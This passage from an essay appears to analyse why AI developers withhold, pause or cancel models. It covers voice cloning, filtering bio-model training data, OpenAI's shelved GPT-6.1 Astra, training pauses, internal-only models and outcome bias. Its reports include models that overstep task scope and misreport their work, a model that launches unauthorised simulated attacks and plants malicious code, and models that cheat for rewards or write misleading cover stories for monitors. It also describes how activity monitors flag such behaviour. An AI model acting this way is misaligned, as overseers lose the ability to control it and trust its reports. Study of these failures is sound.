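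Microsoft designed VibeVoice for long conversations, not for copying a voice from a three-second clip, so it is not a direct substitute for VALL-E 2. But the company warned that people could use it for impersonation and fraud, the same dangers it had listed for VALL-E 2. Microsoft's decision to hold back VALL-E 2 did not bind its other speech researchers.

OpenAI also hoped the preview would persuade banks to stop using voices as passwords and help the public learn that recordings can be fake. It had been demonstrating the technology to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023. If these warnings led banks to change their systems sooner, the change would help protect against voice clones made with any software, including other suppliers'. OpenAI has not published evidence that this happened.

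### Withheld results and restricted tools

Chemistry researchers have faced a similar choice about releasing a result rather than a model. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) that a model designed to find medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The researchers published the warning but withheld the molecules and the technical details needed to repeat the work.

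The researchers did not make any of the compounds, so the figure of 40,000 counts a computer's untested predictions. Ordinary readers cannot check how many of the new candidates would be dangerous or even possible to make, because the details they would need could also help a poisoner. The warning did not depend on the exact number, because the known weapons in the output were enough to show that the concern was real.

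When Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published their research on AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, they withheld the model's code and weights. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they bind to other molecules. Scientists could use it through a free website, but only for non-commercial work, with a daily limit on predictions and a restricted choice of molecules. Many scientists objected that they could not properly check the results or build on them. In November 2024 Google DeepMind published the code and began giving the weights to academic researchers on request.

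Outsiders could test AlphaFold 3 from the first day, but only on the molecules the website accepted. The motive for this limit was also mixed. Isomorphic Labs uses the technology to develop drugs, so preventing competitors from testing their own drug candidates had obvious commercial value, whatever it contributed to safety.

### Models released with a gap

Evo 2 is a model of DNA from the Arc Institute, an American research organisation. It was trained on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA and RNA, and can analyse genetic sequences and write new ones. To reduce the risk of misuse, its developers removed from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. Progress Educational Trust, a British genetics charity, describes the exclusion as covering viruses that infect humans, but it covers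 viruses that infect any eukaryote.

Evo 2's predecessor also lacked animal viruses, according to a comparison by NVIDIA, but it was trained only on the genomes of bacteria and the viruses that attack them, so animal viruses would have been out of place anyway. Evo 2's training data covers all the main branches of life, including humans, so leaving these viruses out was a more substantial choice.

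The Arc Institute explains in *AI can now model and design the genetic code* that it has published the training data, code and weights. An outsider can therefore search the data to check whether the developers removed the viruses they said they had removed, and can test whether the model does badly on those viruses. Neither check is possible with VALL-E 2.

The developers of ESM3, a protein model, took a similar approach with the version they released openly. They left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data and found that it became substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, while losing little elsewhere. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of filtering as the preferred safeguard for biological models.

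A poor score on viruses does not by itself show that the filter worked. The model might have scored poorly even with the full data, because some viral proteins are hard to predict. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed. To find out, researchers need an otherwise identical model trained on the full data.

### Building the twin

Maiwald and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute or the University of Oxford, built such twins for ESM-2, an older and widely used protein model. They trained versions at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on the full data and others on data filtered to remove viral proteins. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only those from viruses that infect humans. They trained all the models for the same number of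 steps.

In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect, and the researchers compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 for the largest model and by 0.068 for the next largest. The researchers found no significant drop for smaller models, because these had learned little about viral mutations even from the full data.

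Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models' score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 and the filtered models' by 0.071, while both rose by about 0.23 on other proteins. In a separate test of predicting which distant parts of a protein touch each other, the largest filtered model lost 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and gained 0.6 on the rest. The loss would affect vaccine researchers who work on viruses, but most other users would not notice it.

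The broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest (4.8 per cent of the data, compared with 0.11 per cent), but it reduced the 650-million-parameter models' general performance on viral sequences only about 1.6 times as much. It did almost no harm to their performance on other proteins, so a cautious developer has little reason to prefer the narrowest filter.

The effect varied widely between viruses, which the averages don't show. In the mutation test, only one family of viruses showed a clear loss in the largest model and accounted for most of the average drop, while some others hardly changed. When the researchers removed only some viral families, performance fell mainly on those families. A developer who reports that a model "does worse on viruses" should therefore say which ones, and an outside tester should not rely on a single overall score.

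These results should be treated with caution. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of the differences between sizes. They studied one design, which is weaker on viral proteins than some competitors, and trained it for fewer steps than the original ESM-2. Most importantly, they measured how well the models predict, not their ability to cause harm, and no benchmark yet connects the two for models of this kind.

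Researchers have found similar effects in language models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered the training data in several stages to remove text about dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. Their largest experiments used models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models kept their general abilities but scored low on questions used as a proxy for dangerous expertise. They also resisted attempts to undo the filtering with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text). Safeguards added after training usually fail much sooner.

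Two other studies from 2026, which Maiwald and colleagues summarise, support the finding about size. Rathi and Radford tested language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues tested models of up to 5 billion. Both found that the difference between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. That is encouraging for developers of larger systems. However, the leading commercial models are far bigger than any of these, and nobody has published the same comparison for them.

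As an alternative to filtering, Roland and colleagues also tried confining the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that a developer could then remove it. One training run can produce a complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. Because the knowledge is removed from the reduced model, a developer could publish that model's weights and keep the complete one private. Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by contrast, share a model and are separated by safeguards around it.

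Later training may restore a capability that a developer left out, so testing the released version does not show whether the capability is gone for good. Maiwald and colleagues concluded that filtering is not a robust safeguard on its own and that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the sensitive data.

They were also careful with their own work, publishing their methods and results but withholding the trained models, the filtered and removed data, and the code for retraining. Their raw data came from public sources, so another laboratory could repeat the comparison, but it would have to retrain the models from scratch.

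## Models that were cancelled, paused or never built

A cancelled model has no users and usually no system card. A paused training run leaves outsiders even less to examine, and a project that nobody started may have no record beyond what the people who discussed it remember. The main evidence for most of these decisions is what companies and their current or former staff choose to say.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

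OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). It did so the day before DevDay, its event for developers.

OpenAI said the new model was worse than earlier ones at staying within the scope of its tasks and at accurately reporting what it had done. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, put the scope problem first. Each fault makes the other worse. If an AI agent deletes too many files from a shared folder and admits it, the user can restore them. If it reports that everything went well, users may not notice until they need the files. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, described the two faults together as potentially dangerous.

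OpenAI published no figures with the announcement. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that the company had not publicly defined what it meant by staying within scope. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but added that the information released did not show how likely it was to cause harm. A model could be worse than its predecessor whether it oversteps in one task in twenty or one in ten thousand.

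OpenAI's next chance to publish figures came on 17 November, with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the highlights of the card's safety overview in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The highlights compare the two new models with GPT-6 Astra but give no figure for GPT-6.1 Astra.

According to those highlights, the GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. That resembles the second fault for which OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but this time the company went ahead. The two decisions may be consistent, because GPT-6.1 Astra may have misreported far more often, or OpenAI may have cancelled it mainly because it overstepped. Without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed or whether OpenAI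 lowered the standard.

OpenAI publishes this kind of result for models it releases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October 2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra and has sections on respecting warnings and avoiding deceptive interactions with users. Terra shares a version number with the cancelled model, but that does not establish how closely the two are related. The addendum shows that, within a month of the cancellation, OpenAI had tests for at least one of the faults it had named and was willing to publish them.

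OpenAI said it would work on the faults and build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, which is the model after pretraining but before the later training that shapes its behaviour. The company therefore gave up a product launch and some of that later training, but kept the base model, the most expensive part of the work. If GPT-6.2 Astra comes from that base model, customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for a stronger Astra than they would have under the October plan.

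Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not remove the cause, and that developers need evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere. A retrained model could pass the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed and still overstep in situations that nobody tested.

GPT-6 Astra remained available to the public. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests in which that model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Among other things, it invented identities to deceive software developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. Jackson reports that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, pointed out that it also attacked targets it had stated were real. Because GPT-6 Astra was flawed too,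 cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra spared customers only the extra risk that model would have added, and OpenAI has not said how large that risk was.

### Who should have decided

Experts who welcomed the cancellation disagreed about what should happen next. Barez wanted independent oversight of how companies make such decisions. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted enforceable rules written by governments, and complained that "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see." Baronchelli found it odd that anyone was debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

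Jackson went further and argued that a private company should not be making the decision at all. He thought OpenAI deserved some credit for this decision, but it had repeatedly failed to secure its models internally, and it apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Its competitors might also be less careful. He wanted governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

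A government veto would take the release decision away from the company rather than check it, and would do less for cases like this one than Jackson's headline implies. A regulator that examines models when companies apply to release them can stop a dangerous launch. It would not normally see a model whose developer had already dropped it, so outsiders would know no more about GPT-6.1 Astra than they do now. To learn about cancelled models, the regulator would need to see test results before the company decides, or companies would have to report the models they shelve. Control over releases also would not cover what a company does with a model on its own computers.

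### The pauses in training

OpenAI's August 2026 pause consisted of several restrictions that began at different times and had different conditions for ending. OpenAI described them in its statement of 18 August.

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face hack | A review of each workload, with new controls where needed |
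| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks | The hack and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same two developments | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| Many Astra training and evaluation workloads | Astra's possible Critical rating | A move to environments that met the strictest security rules |

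As one of these conditions, OpenAI began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tool-based evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the model activity it covered.

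The condition about alignment was much looser. OpenAI wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" with its largest run, but it did not say which tests would count or what score would be enough. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI restarted one large run on 28 August after introducing stricter safety and security requirements for the training environments, and that some smaller experimental runs stayed paused. An outside assessor could check whether those environments were isolated from the internet, but without a published standard, even a well-informed one could not determine whether OpenAI had collected enough evidence of alignment by that date.

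OpenAI's explanation of the trigger also varied a little. Its statement listed the Hugging Face hack as one of two developments behind the slowdown. But the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the hack had underlined the urgency, according to Fortune (2026). These accounts are compatible if OpenAI was already planning better safeguards and the hack brought them forward, which would explain the timing of the pause.

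Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. It was the first such pause OpenAI had announced on this scale, but Fortune would not have known about an earlier one that the company kept private. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) was more careful, reporting that this "could be" the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. A White House official confirmed to Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. This is limited outside support for OpenAI's account, because the official confirmed what the company planned but not what its computers were doing.

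OpenAI continued to train models during the pause. Some Astra work met the new requirements and carried on, and safety research was the first to move to the secure environments. The company wrote that the measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure for either. A company that pauses for two weeks loses two weeks of computing if its chips stand idle, but much less if they run experiments it would have needed anyway.

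The Guardian reported on 27 September that OpenAI had again stopped training its latest models as reports mounted of AI agents going rogue. Jackson sees this halt and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a day later as part of the same pattern. The reported problems were broader than in August, when OpenAI cited one hack and one set of test results. The second halt came about a month after the large run restarted, which suggests that meeting the August conditions had not solved the problem. However, some of the incidents may have predated the new safeguards, so the halt does not prove that those safeguards failed.

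In August, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had paused some training too.

By August the large labs were using "pacing" to describe early access for selected partners, slower releases and actual pauses in training, and several had signed a joint letter on "Pacing the Frontier". Axios observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Counting every statement about "pacing" as a pause would therefore include some measures that did not affect training.

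### Models that stay inside the company

In November 2026, Mills reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, described those models as far more capable than anything on sale and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

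They gave two main reasons. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. Models also show less of their reasoning as they improve. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced ones have hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some of the insiders think these problems can be fixed. Others want their companies to stop training new models.

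The number of sources makes it likely that the disagreement is real and widespread, but the report is not evidence of a decision to hold back. Mills identifies no model that OpenAI or Anthropic has permanently ruled out releasing. A company may have shelved an unreleased model for safety, but the model may also be unfinished, too expensive to run or waiting for its launch date. The sources' fear that executives would put profit before safety also suggests that some sources expected these models to go on sale.

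OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when doing so was costly. Both statements leave the companies free to release any particular model.

Developers can make extensive use of a model without releasing it. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of other mathematical problems. The public learned of these models because the companies announced the results. If a developer uses a model internally to write code or run experiments, the public may never learn that it exists.

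Keeping such a model inside the company prevents criminals from simply opening an account and asking it for help. But the model may work on the company's own code and research systems, where a model that evades its monitors could do more damage than in a customer's chat window.

System cards give some information about internal use, but mostly for models that eventually go on sale. The GPT-6.2 card has a section on how OpenAI used the two models internally, and the controls it describes were similar to those for outside customers, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI also calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it has deployed externally that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, a measure of how much a model can speed up AI research. That wording leaves open whether an internal model had reached the threshold earlier.

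Mills describes some people who would make the separation permanent. The companies would keep their most capable models to themselves and sell products built with them for business, science and mathematics. This might reduce misuse, but it would also benefit the companies, because only they would have the strongest models for their own research. A model held back in this way could be a company's most valuable asset, unlike an ordinary shelved product, which earns its maker nothing.

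### Systems never built or never offered

The best-known older cases concern face recognition. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told a technology conference that Google had built a tool to identify people from photographs and had decided not to release it. He said that, as far as he knew, it was the only technology the company had built and then stopped. Google withheld the ability to identify strangers but still used face recognition in Find My Face, an optional feature introduced that December, which suggested name tags for people in photographs on its Google+ social network.

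Facebook's experiment took longer to come to light. In *Your Face Belongs to Us* (2023), Kashmir Hill, a reporter at The New York Times, describes a demonstration at the company in early 2017. An engineer wore a baseball cap with a smartphone fixed to the brim, and the phone spoke the names of the people in front of it. Facebook never released the tool. Privacy concerns and legal risk are both plausible reasons, since the company was already being sued in Illinois over its photo-tagging feature, a case it later settled for $650 million.

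Clearview AI, a small New York company, then sold a face-recognition app of a kind that the two giants had not sold. Hill revealed in January 2020 that police forces were using the app to match a photograph of a stranger against more than three billion images, which Clearview had copied from Facebook, YouTube and other websites. The company said that more than 600 law-enforcement agencies had started using it in the previous year.

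Google's and Facebook's restraint therefore did not stop another company from building the technology. It may have delayed it, but the nearly nine years between Schmidt's remark and Hill's report are a poor measure of the delay, because face recognition improved greatly in that time and a small company could not have built Clearview's product in 2011. The restraint probably had more effect on who could use the technology. Clearview sold mainly to the police, while Google or Facebook could have put a similar tool on the phones of hundreds of millions of people.

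In December 2018 Kent Walker, a senior executive at Google, wrote on the company's blog that Google Cloud had chosen not to offer a general-purpose face-recognition service until it had worked through important questions of technology and policy. The decision is unusually well documented for a product that was never built, because the post has a date and an author and names what Google was holding back. Amazon and Microsoft were already selling such services, which shows that there was a market, and Google's photo software could already group pictures by face. However, there is no sign that Google had planned a launch, and Walker described a postponement with no end date.

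Other decisions became public only because journalists asked. In 2021 Reuters interviewed the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM. They disclosed that Google had turned down a financial firm that wanted help deciding whom to lend to, and had blocked new features for analysing emotions. IBM had rejected a client's request for an advanced face-recognition system. Outsiders could not have noticed that any of these projects was missing.

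Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay of March 2023, that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company said it was now beginning to offer Claude because the gap between the model and the best public systems had narrowed. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

Evidence from the time supports part of this account. In April 2022 Anthropic's researchers published a paper on training a conversational assistant with 52 billion parameters, so the company had the skills to build one that spring. The paper does not show that Anthropic could have run a public service for millions of people, or that it would have launched one if it had not been worried about speeding up the race. Those claims rest on the company's own later account, published in the month it launched Claude. Internal messages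 or a launch plan from 2022 would be much stronger evidence.

### Why a count would be unreliable

The known cases reached the public in very different ways.

| Case | When the decision was in force | When the public learned of it | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's tool for identifying strangers | By 2011 | 2011 | Its executive chairman, at a conference |
| Facebook's talking phone | From 2017 | By 2023 | A journalist |
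| Google Cloud's face-recognition service | By December 2018 | December 2018 | The company |
| The first Claude | From spring 2022 | March 2023 | The company |
| OpenAI's August pause | Summer 2026 | August 2026 | The company |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | September 2026 | The company and the press |

The table leaves out decisions that are still secret, such as any from 2026 that will come to light only in 2030. The last two rows therefore cannot show whether companies now hold back more often or disclose such decisions faster. Delays between decision and disclosure will always seem short in recent years, because only the cases disclosed quickly are known.

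Some kinds of decision are also more likely to become public than others. Suppose that nine in ten cancelled launches become public, but only one in twenty decisions not to start a project. A list of nine cancellations and two unstarted projects would then represent about ten cancellations and forty unstarted projects. If only one in a hundred decisions not to start became public, the same list would represent two hundred unstarted projects. Nobody knows the real rate, because calculating it would require a complete list of such decisions, and none exists.

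Some entries on such a list would also be wrong. People who recall a decision years later know how things turned out, and may remember a vague worry as a firm refusal. Schmidt's account is stronger than most in one respect, because he gave it long before Clearview became a scandal and so could not have been trying to distance Google from it. Later accounts deserve more caution, especially when they benefit the teller or the company involved.

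It is also unclear what counts as one decision. OpenAI's August measures could be one decision, the four in the table above, or dozens, since staff reviewed the affected research workloads individually. Google's policy on face recognition might count once, or once for every customer it would have turned away. A total would depend as much on how decisions were counted as on how often companies held anything back.

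Access to the people in charge would not solve the problem either, because a team in a large company can drop an idea that seems dangerous without anyone senior hearing of it. Schmidt had been Google's chief executive for a decade, and he still qualified his claim about the face-recognition tool with "as far as I know".

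## How unseen decisions distort the view of safety work

If most decisions to hold back stay out of sight, people who judge AI safety work see only part of it. According to a familiar argument, people judge by events and successful prevention produces none, so they give prevention too little credit and whoever controls the budget spends too little on it.

Harbour, the hypothetical lab that shelved its coding model, illustrates this argument. No hospital suffers a break-in, nobody at the hospitals knows that one was possible, and the only visible result of Harbour's decision is that forty customers are disappointed.

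Writers call this the prevention paradox or the preparedness paradox. The first name can mislead because the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used it in 1981 for a different idea, that most cases of a disease can come from the many people at low or moderate risk rather than the few at high risk. The argument about unseen success is weaker than its popularity suggests. Good evidence supports some of its steps, but its conclusion looks wrong in at least one famous case.

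### Whether prevention leaves a trace

The effect of disaster prevention can be measured across many places and years, even though nobody can identify the flood that a levee prevented in a particular year. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending on disaster preparedness in American counties with the damage those counties later suffered, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for nationwide changes.

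A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles led to about 0.1 per cent less damage in the next. Because damage averaged $47 billion a cycle and preparedness spending only $670 million over two, each dollar saved about $7 within one cycle and about $15 over the life of the project, after allowing for interest and wear. An extra dollar would probably save somewhat less than these averages, because governments tend to pay for the most urgent projects first.

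Healy and Malhotra needed more than 9,000 observations to find this effect, which a resident looking at an undamaged house could not have seen. Researchers have no such collection of similar AI systems, some held back and some released, so the claim that successful prevention leaves no trace is closer to the truth for AI than for floods.

### Judging a decision by its result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether people judge a decision by its outcome even when they know what the decision-maker knew. In the first of their five experiments, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. The students rated the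 doctor's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions.

This is outcome bias, in which people let the result of a decision affect how they judge it, even though they already know everything the decision-maker knew. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, with its main predictions and methods fixed in advance. Each person saw either the success or the failure version. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Even the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count gave higher ratings after a success (1.71, against 0.96).

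Baron and Hershey's third experiment comes closest to a decision to hold back, because it varied the outcome of the option a person turned down. In one case, a man chose $200 over an 80 per cent chance of $300, then learned what the gamble would have paid. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his choice 15.1 on average if he would have won nothing and 9.3 if he would have won the $300. So people do give credit for caution, and they give more when they learn that the bolder choice would have gone badly.

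When an AI model is shelved, nobody learns what would have happened if it had been released. Baron and Hershey always told the students in their experiments the outcome, and Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither their own study nor the original included a version without one. The experiments therefore show that people rely on outcomes when they know them. We can only guess how people rate a decision with no visible outcome, which is the case that matters most here.

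Lucky decision-makers also gain trust. In the fifth experiment, 111 students imagined a partner drawing cards for both of them, and each red card paid $20. For 58 of the students, the partner drew first from a deck of unknown make-up and then from an ordinary one. Switching decks was sensible if the first card was black and a small mistake if it was red. Yet after two wins, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Similarly, a developer that releases a dangerous model may look competent if no harm follows.

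Baron and Hershey accept that judging a decision by its results makes sense when the judge lacks the decision-maker's information, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. Outsiders are often in that position with AI developers. If a released model causes a disaster, they can reasonably suspect that the tests gave some warning. A year without incident after a release is weaker evidence of good judgement, because even a reckless release will often do no harm.

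### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra studied whether voters reward governments for preparing for disasters, using county results from the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

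These results support the claim that prevention gets too little credit and money, but they give less support to the usual explanation, that voters don't see it. When Healy and Malhotra divided relief into types, they found that voters rewarded direct payments to individuals but not collective relief, such as clearing debris, which anyone could see. Voters also rewarded large preparedness projects no more than small ones, though large projects should be easier to notice. Voters may care more about receiving money themselves than about whether they can see what the government did. The data cannot settle this, because only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals and Healy and Malhotra had no measure of press coverage.

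Some kinds of prevention are popular. The US government invested heavily in airport security after the September 2001 attacks, and Healy and Malhotra suggest that this highly visible effort may even have received too much attention. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64 per cent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control. The measure won majorities even in Los Angeles and Orange counties, which would not benefit directly from most of the work.

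Such interest can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents ranked repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked different questions, so the real fall was probably smaller than it looks.

There is some evidence that people credit prevention once they are told about it. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research, published in the journal *Political Behavior*, which found that voters' opposition to such spending came less from a lack of experience of disasters than from a lack of information, or from mistaken ideas about how preparedness compares with relief.

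This may also affect votes. Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 per cent higher in their counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call the figure only suggestive, because they could not rule out other differences between the counties.

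Several experts praised OpenAI as soon as they heard it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Restraint can evidently win approval when people know about it, so it matters more that most such decisions are kept secret.

### What companies reward

Managers are a closer comparison than voters to the people who set an AI developer's safety budget, and they know about decisions that the public never hears of. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) examines why companies so often abandon improvement programmes that work. The title comes from an engineer at a car company. Over a decade, Repenning and Sterman carried out more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, and built models of what they found.

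A manager who misses a target can press staff to work harder or give them time to fix the causes. Pressure raises output at once, while fixing the causes lowers it at first, because machines have to stop for maintenance, and the gains arrive months or years later. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who needs six more hours of production from each worker every week. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees six extra hours, concludes that the staff had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of the pressure threefold.

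The neglected machines break down later, when few people connect the failure with its cause. Whoever rescues the production line is treated as a hero and promoted, and then tends to promote similar people. One project leader told the researchers about being promoted this way. The evidence on promotion comes from interviews like this one rather than a count of who was and wasn't promoted, so it shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

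Two of the companies, Du Pont and BP, escaped it. At Du Pont, a chemical maker, a team turned its model of plant maintenance into a game in which players could see the effects of years of neglect or care in a few hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent at plants that adopted the programme, while they rose by 7 per cent at 23 comparable plants. BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, used the same game. Its maintenance costs first rose by 30 per cent in six months, as managers had learned to expect from playing the game. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998.

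Managers at Lima could credit prevention because pumps fail often enough for the failures to be counted. An AI developer can similarly credit the prevention of small failures, such as a model's attempts to get out of a test environment, but not of a catastrophe that it expects to happen once or never. The costs of prevention are easy to state. OpenAI gave a figure for the computing cost of its new monitoring but published none for the harm avoided.

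Du Pont's programme also lost resources despite its success. Company-wide cost-cutting reduced its staff and limited its expansion. A member of the modelling team had predicted much the same would happen once the problems declined.

### The Year 2000 problem

The best-known dispute about prevention is over the Y2K computer bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent the late 1990s finding and repairing these programs. The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, puts the total cost of preparation at around $300 billion, and *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) cites estimates as high as $500 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and the dispute is over whether this was because the repairs worked or because there had been little to repair.

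Quiggin, an Australian economist, argues that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems, yet it had no serious trouble. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing reopened in January with few problems. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, which tested their systems early. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35 per cent of all failures to occur that year, but nobody reported the failure of a critical system. Quiggin thinks most organisations should have waited and fixed faults as they appeared.

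Defenders of the spending had several answers. A US Senate committee subtitled its final report "Crisis Averted" (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Y2K Aftermath*, 2000). The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries escaped because they depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. Quiggin finds this explanation absurd for Italy, a rich country where computers were widely used.

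A better objection is that Italy may have prepared more than it appeared to. Commentators said its government spent £1.6 million, but according to Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* this covered only the running costs of its co-ordinating body. Italy may also have used information and repairs that the United States had paid for. Quiggin replies that Australia should then have done the same. That is a fair point about Australia's budget, but if Italy did benefit from repairs made elsewhere, other countries' preventive work was part of the reason it had few problems that January.

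A U.S. House subcommittee concluded that federal agencies had not wasted the $8 billion or more they spent on Y2K. As proof, its chairman said that private companies had also spent heavily and that their boards would never have let them waste the money (Computerworld, *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K*, 2000).

Quiggin's account of the incentives undermines this proof. Managers who argued for waiting stood to gain little if they were right, and risked blame or even a lawsuit if something failed. Demanding full repairs carried almost no risk, because if nothing failed in January, the repairs would seem to have worked. Private companies and government had the same incentives, so both could have overspent.

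Quiggin has the stronger case on small businesses and everyday devices, where many owners did nothing and suffered little harm. The evidence is thinner for critical systems, since even Italy repaired some of them. Governments could have investigated, but the Australian government's 17-page account of its programme included no comparison of costs and benefits.

Whoever is right, the episode does not fit the prevention paradox. Societies spent hundreds of billions on a danger before it had caused any disaster. The danger had a fixed date and wide publicity, and managers expected to be blamed if things went wrong. When no disaster came, nobody could prove that the spending had been unnecessary, which protected those responsible for it. Unseen outcomes can therefore lead to too much prevention as well as too little. Likewise, an AI developer that shelves a harmless model can claim to have averted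 a disaster, and outsiders will struggle to refute the claim.

### Counting only the releases

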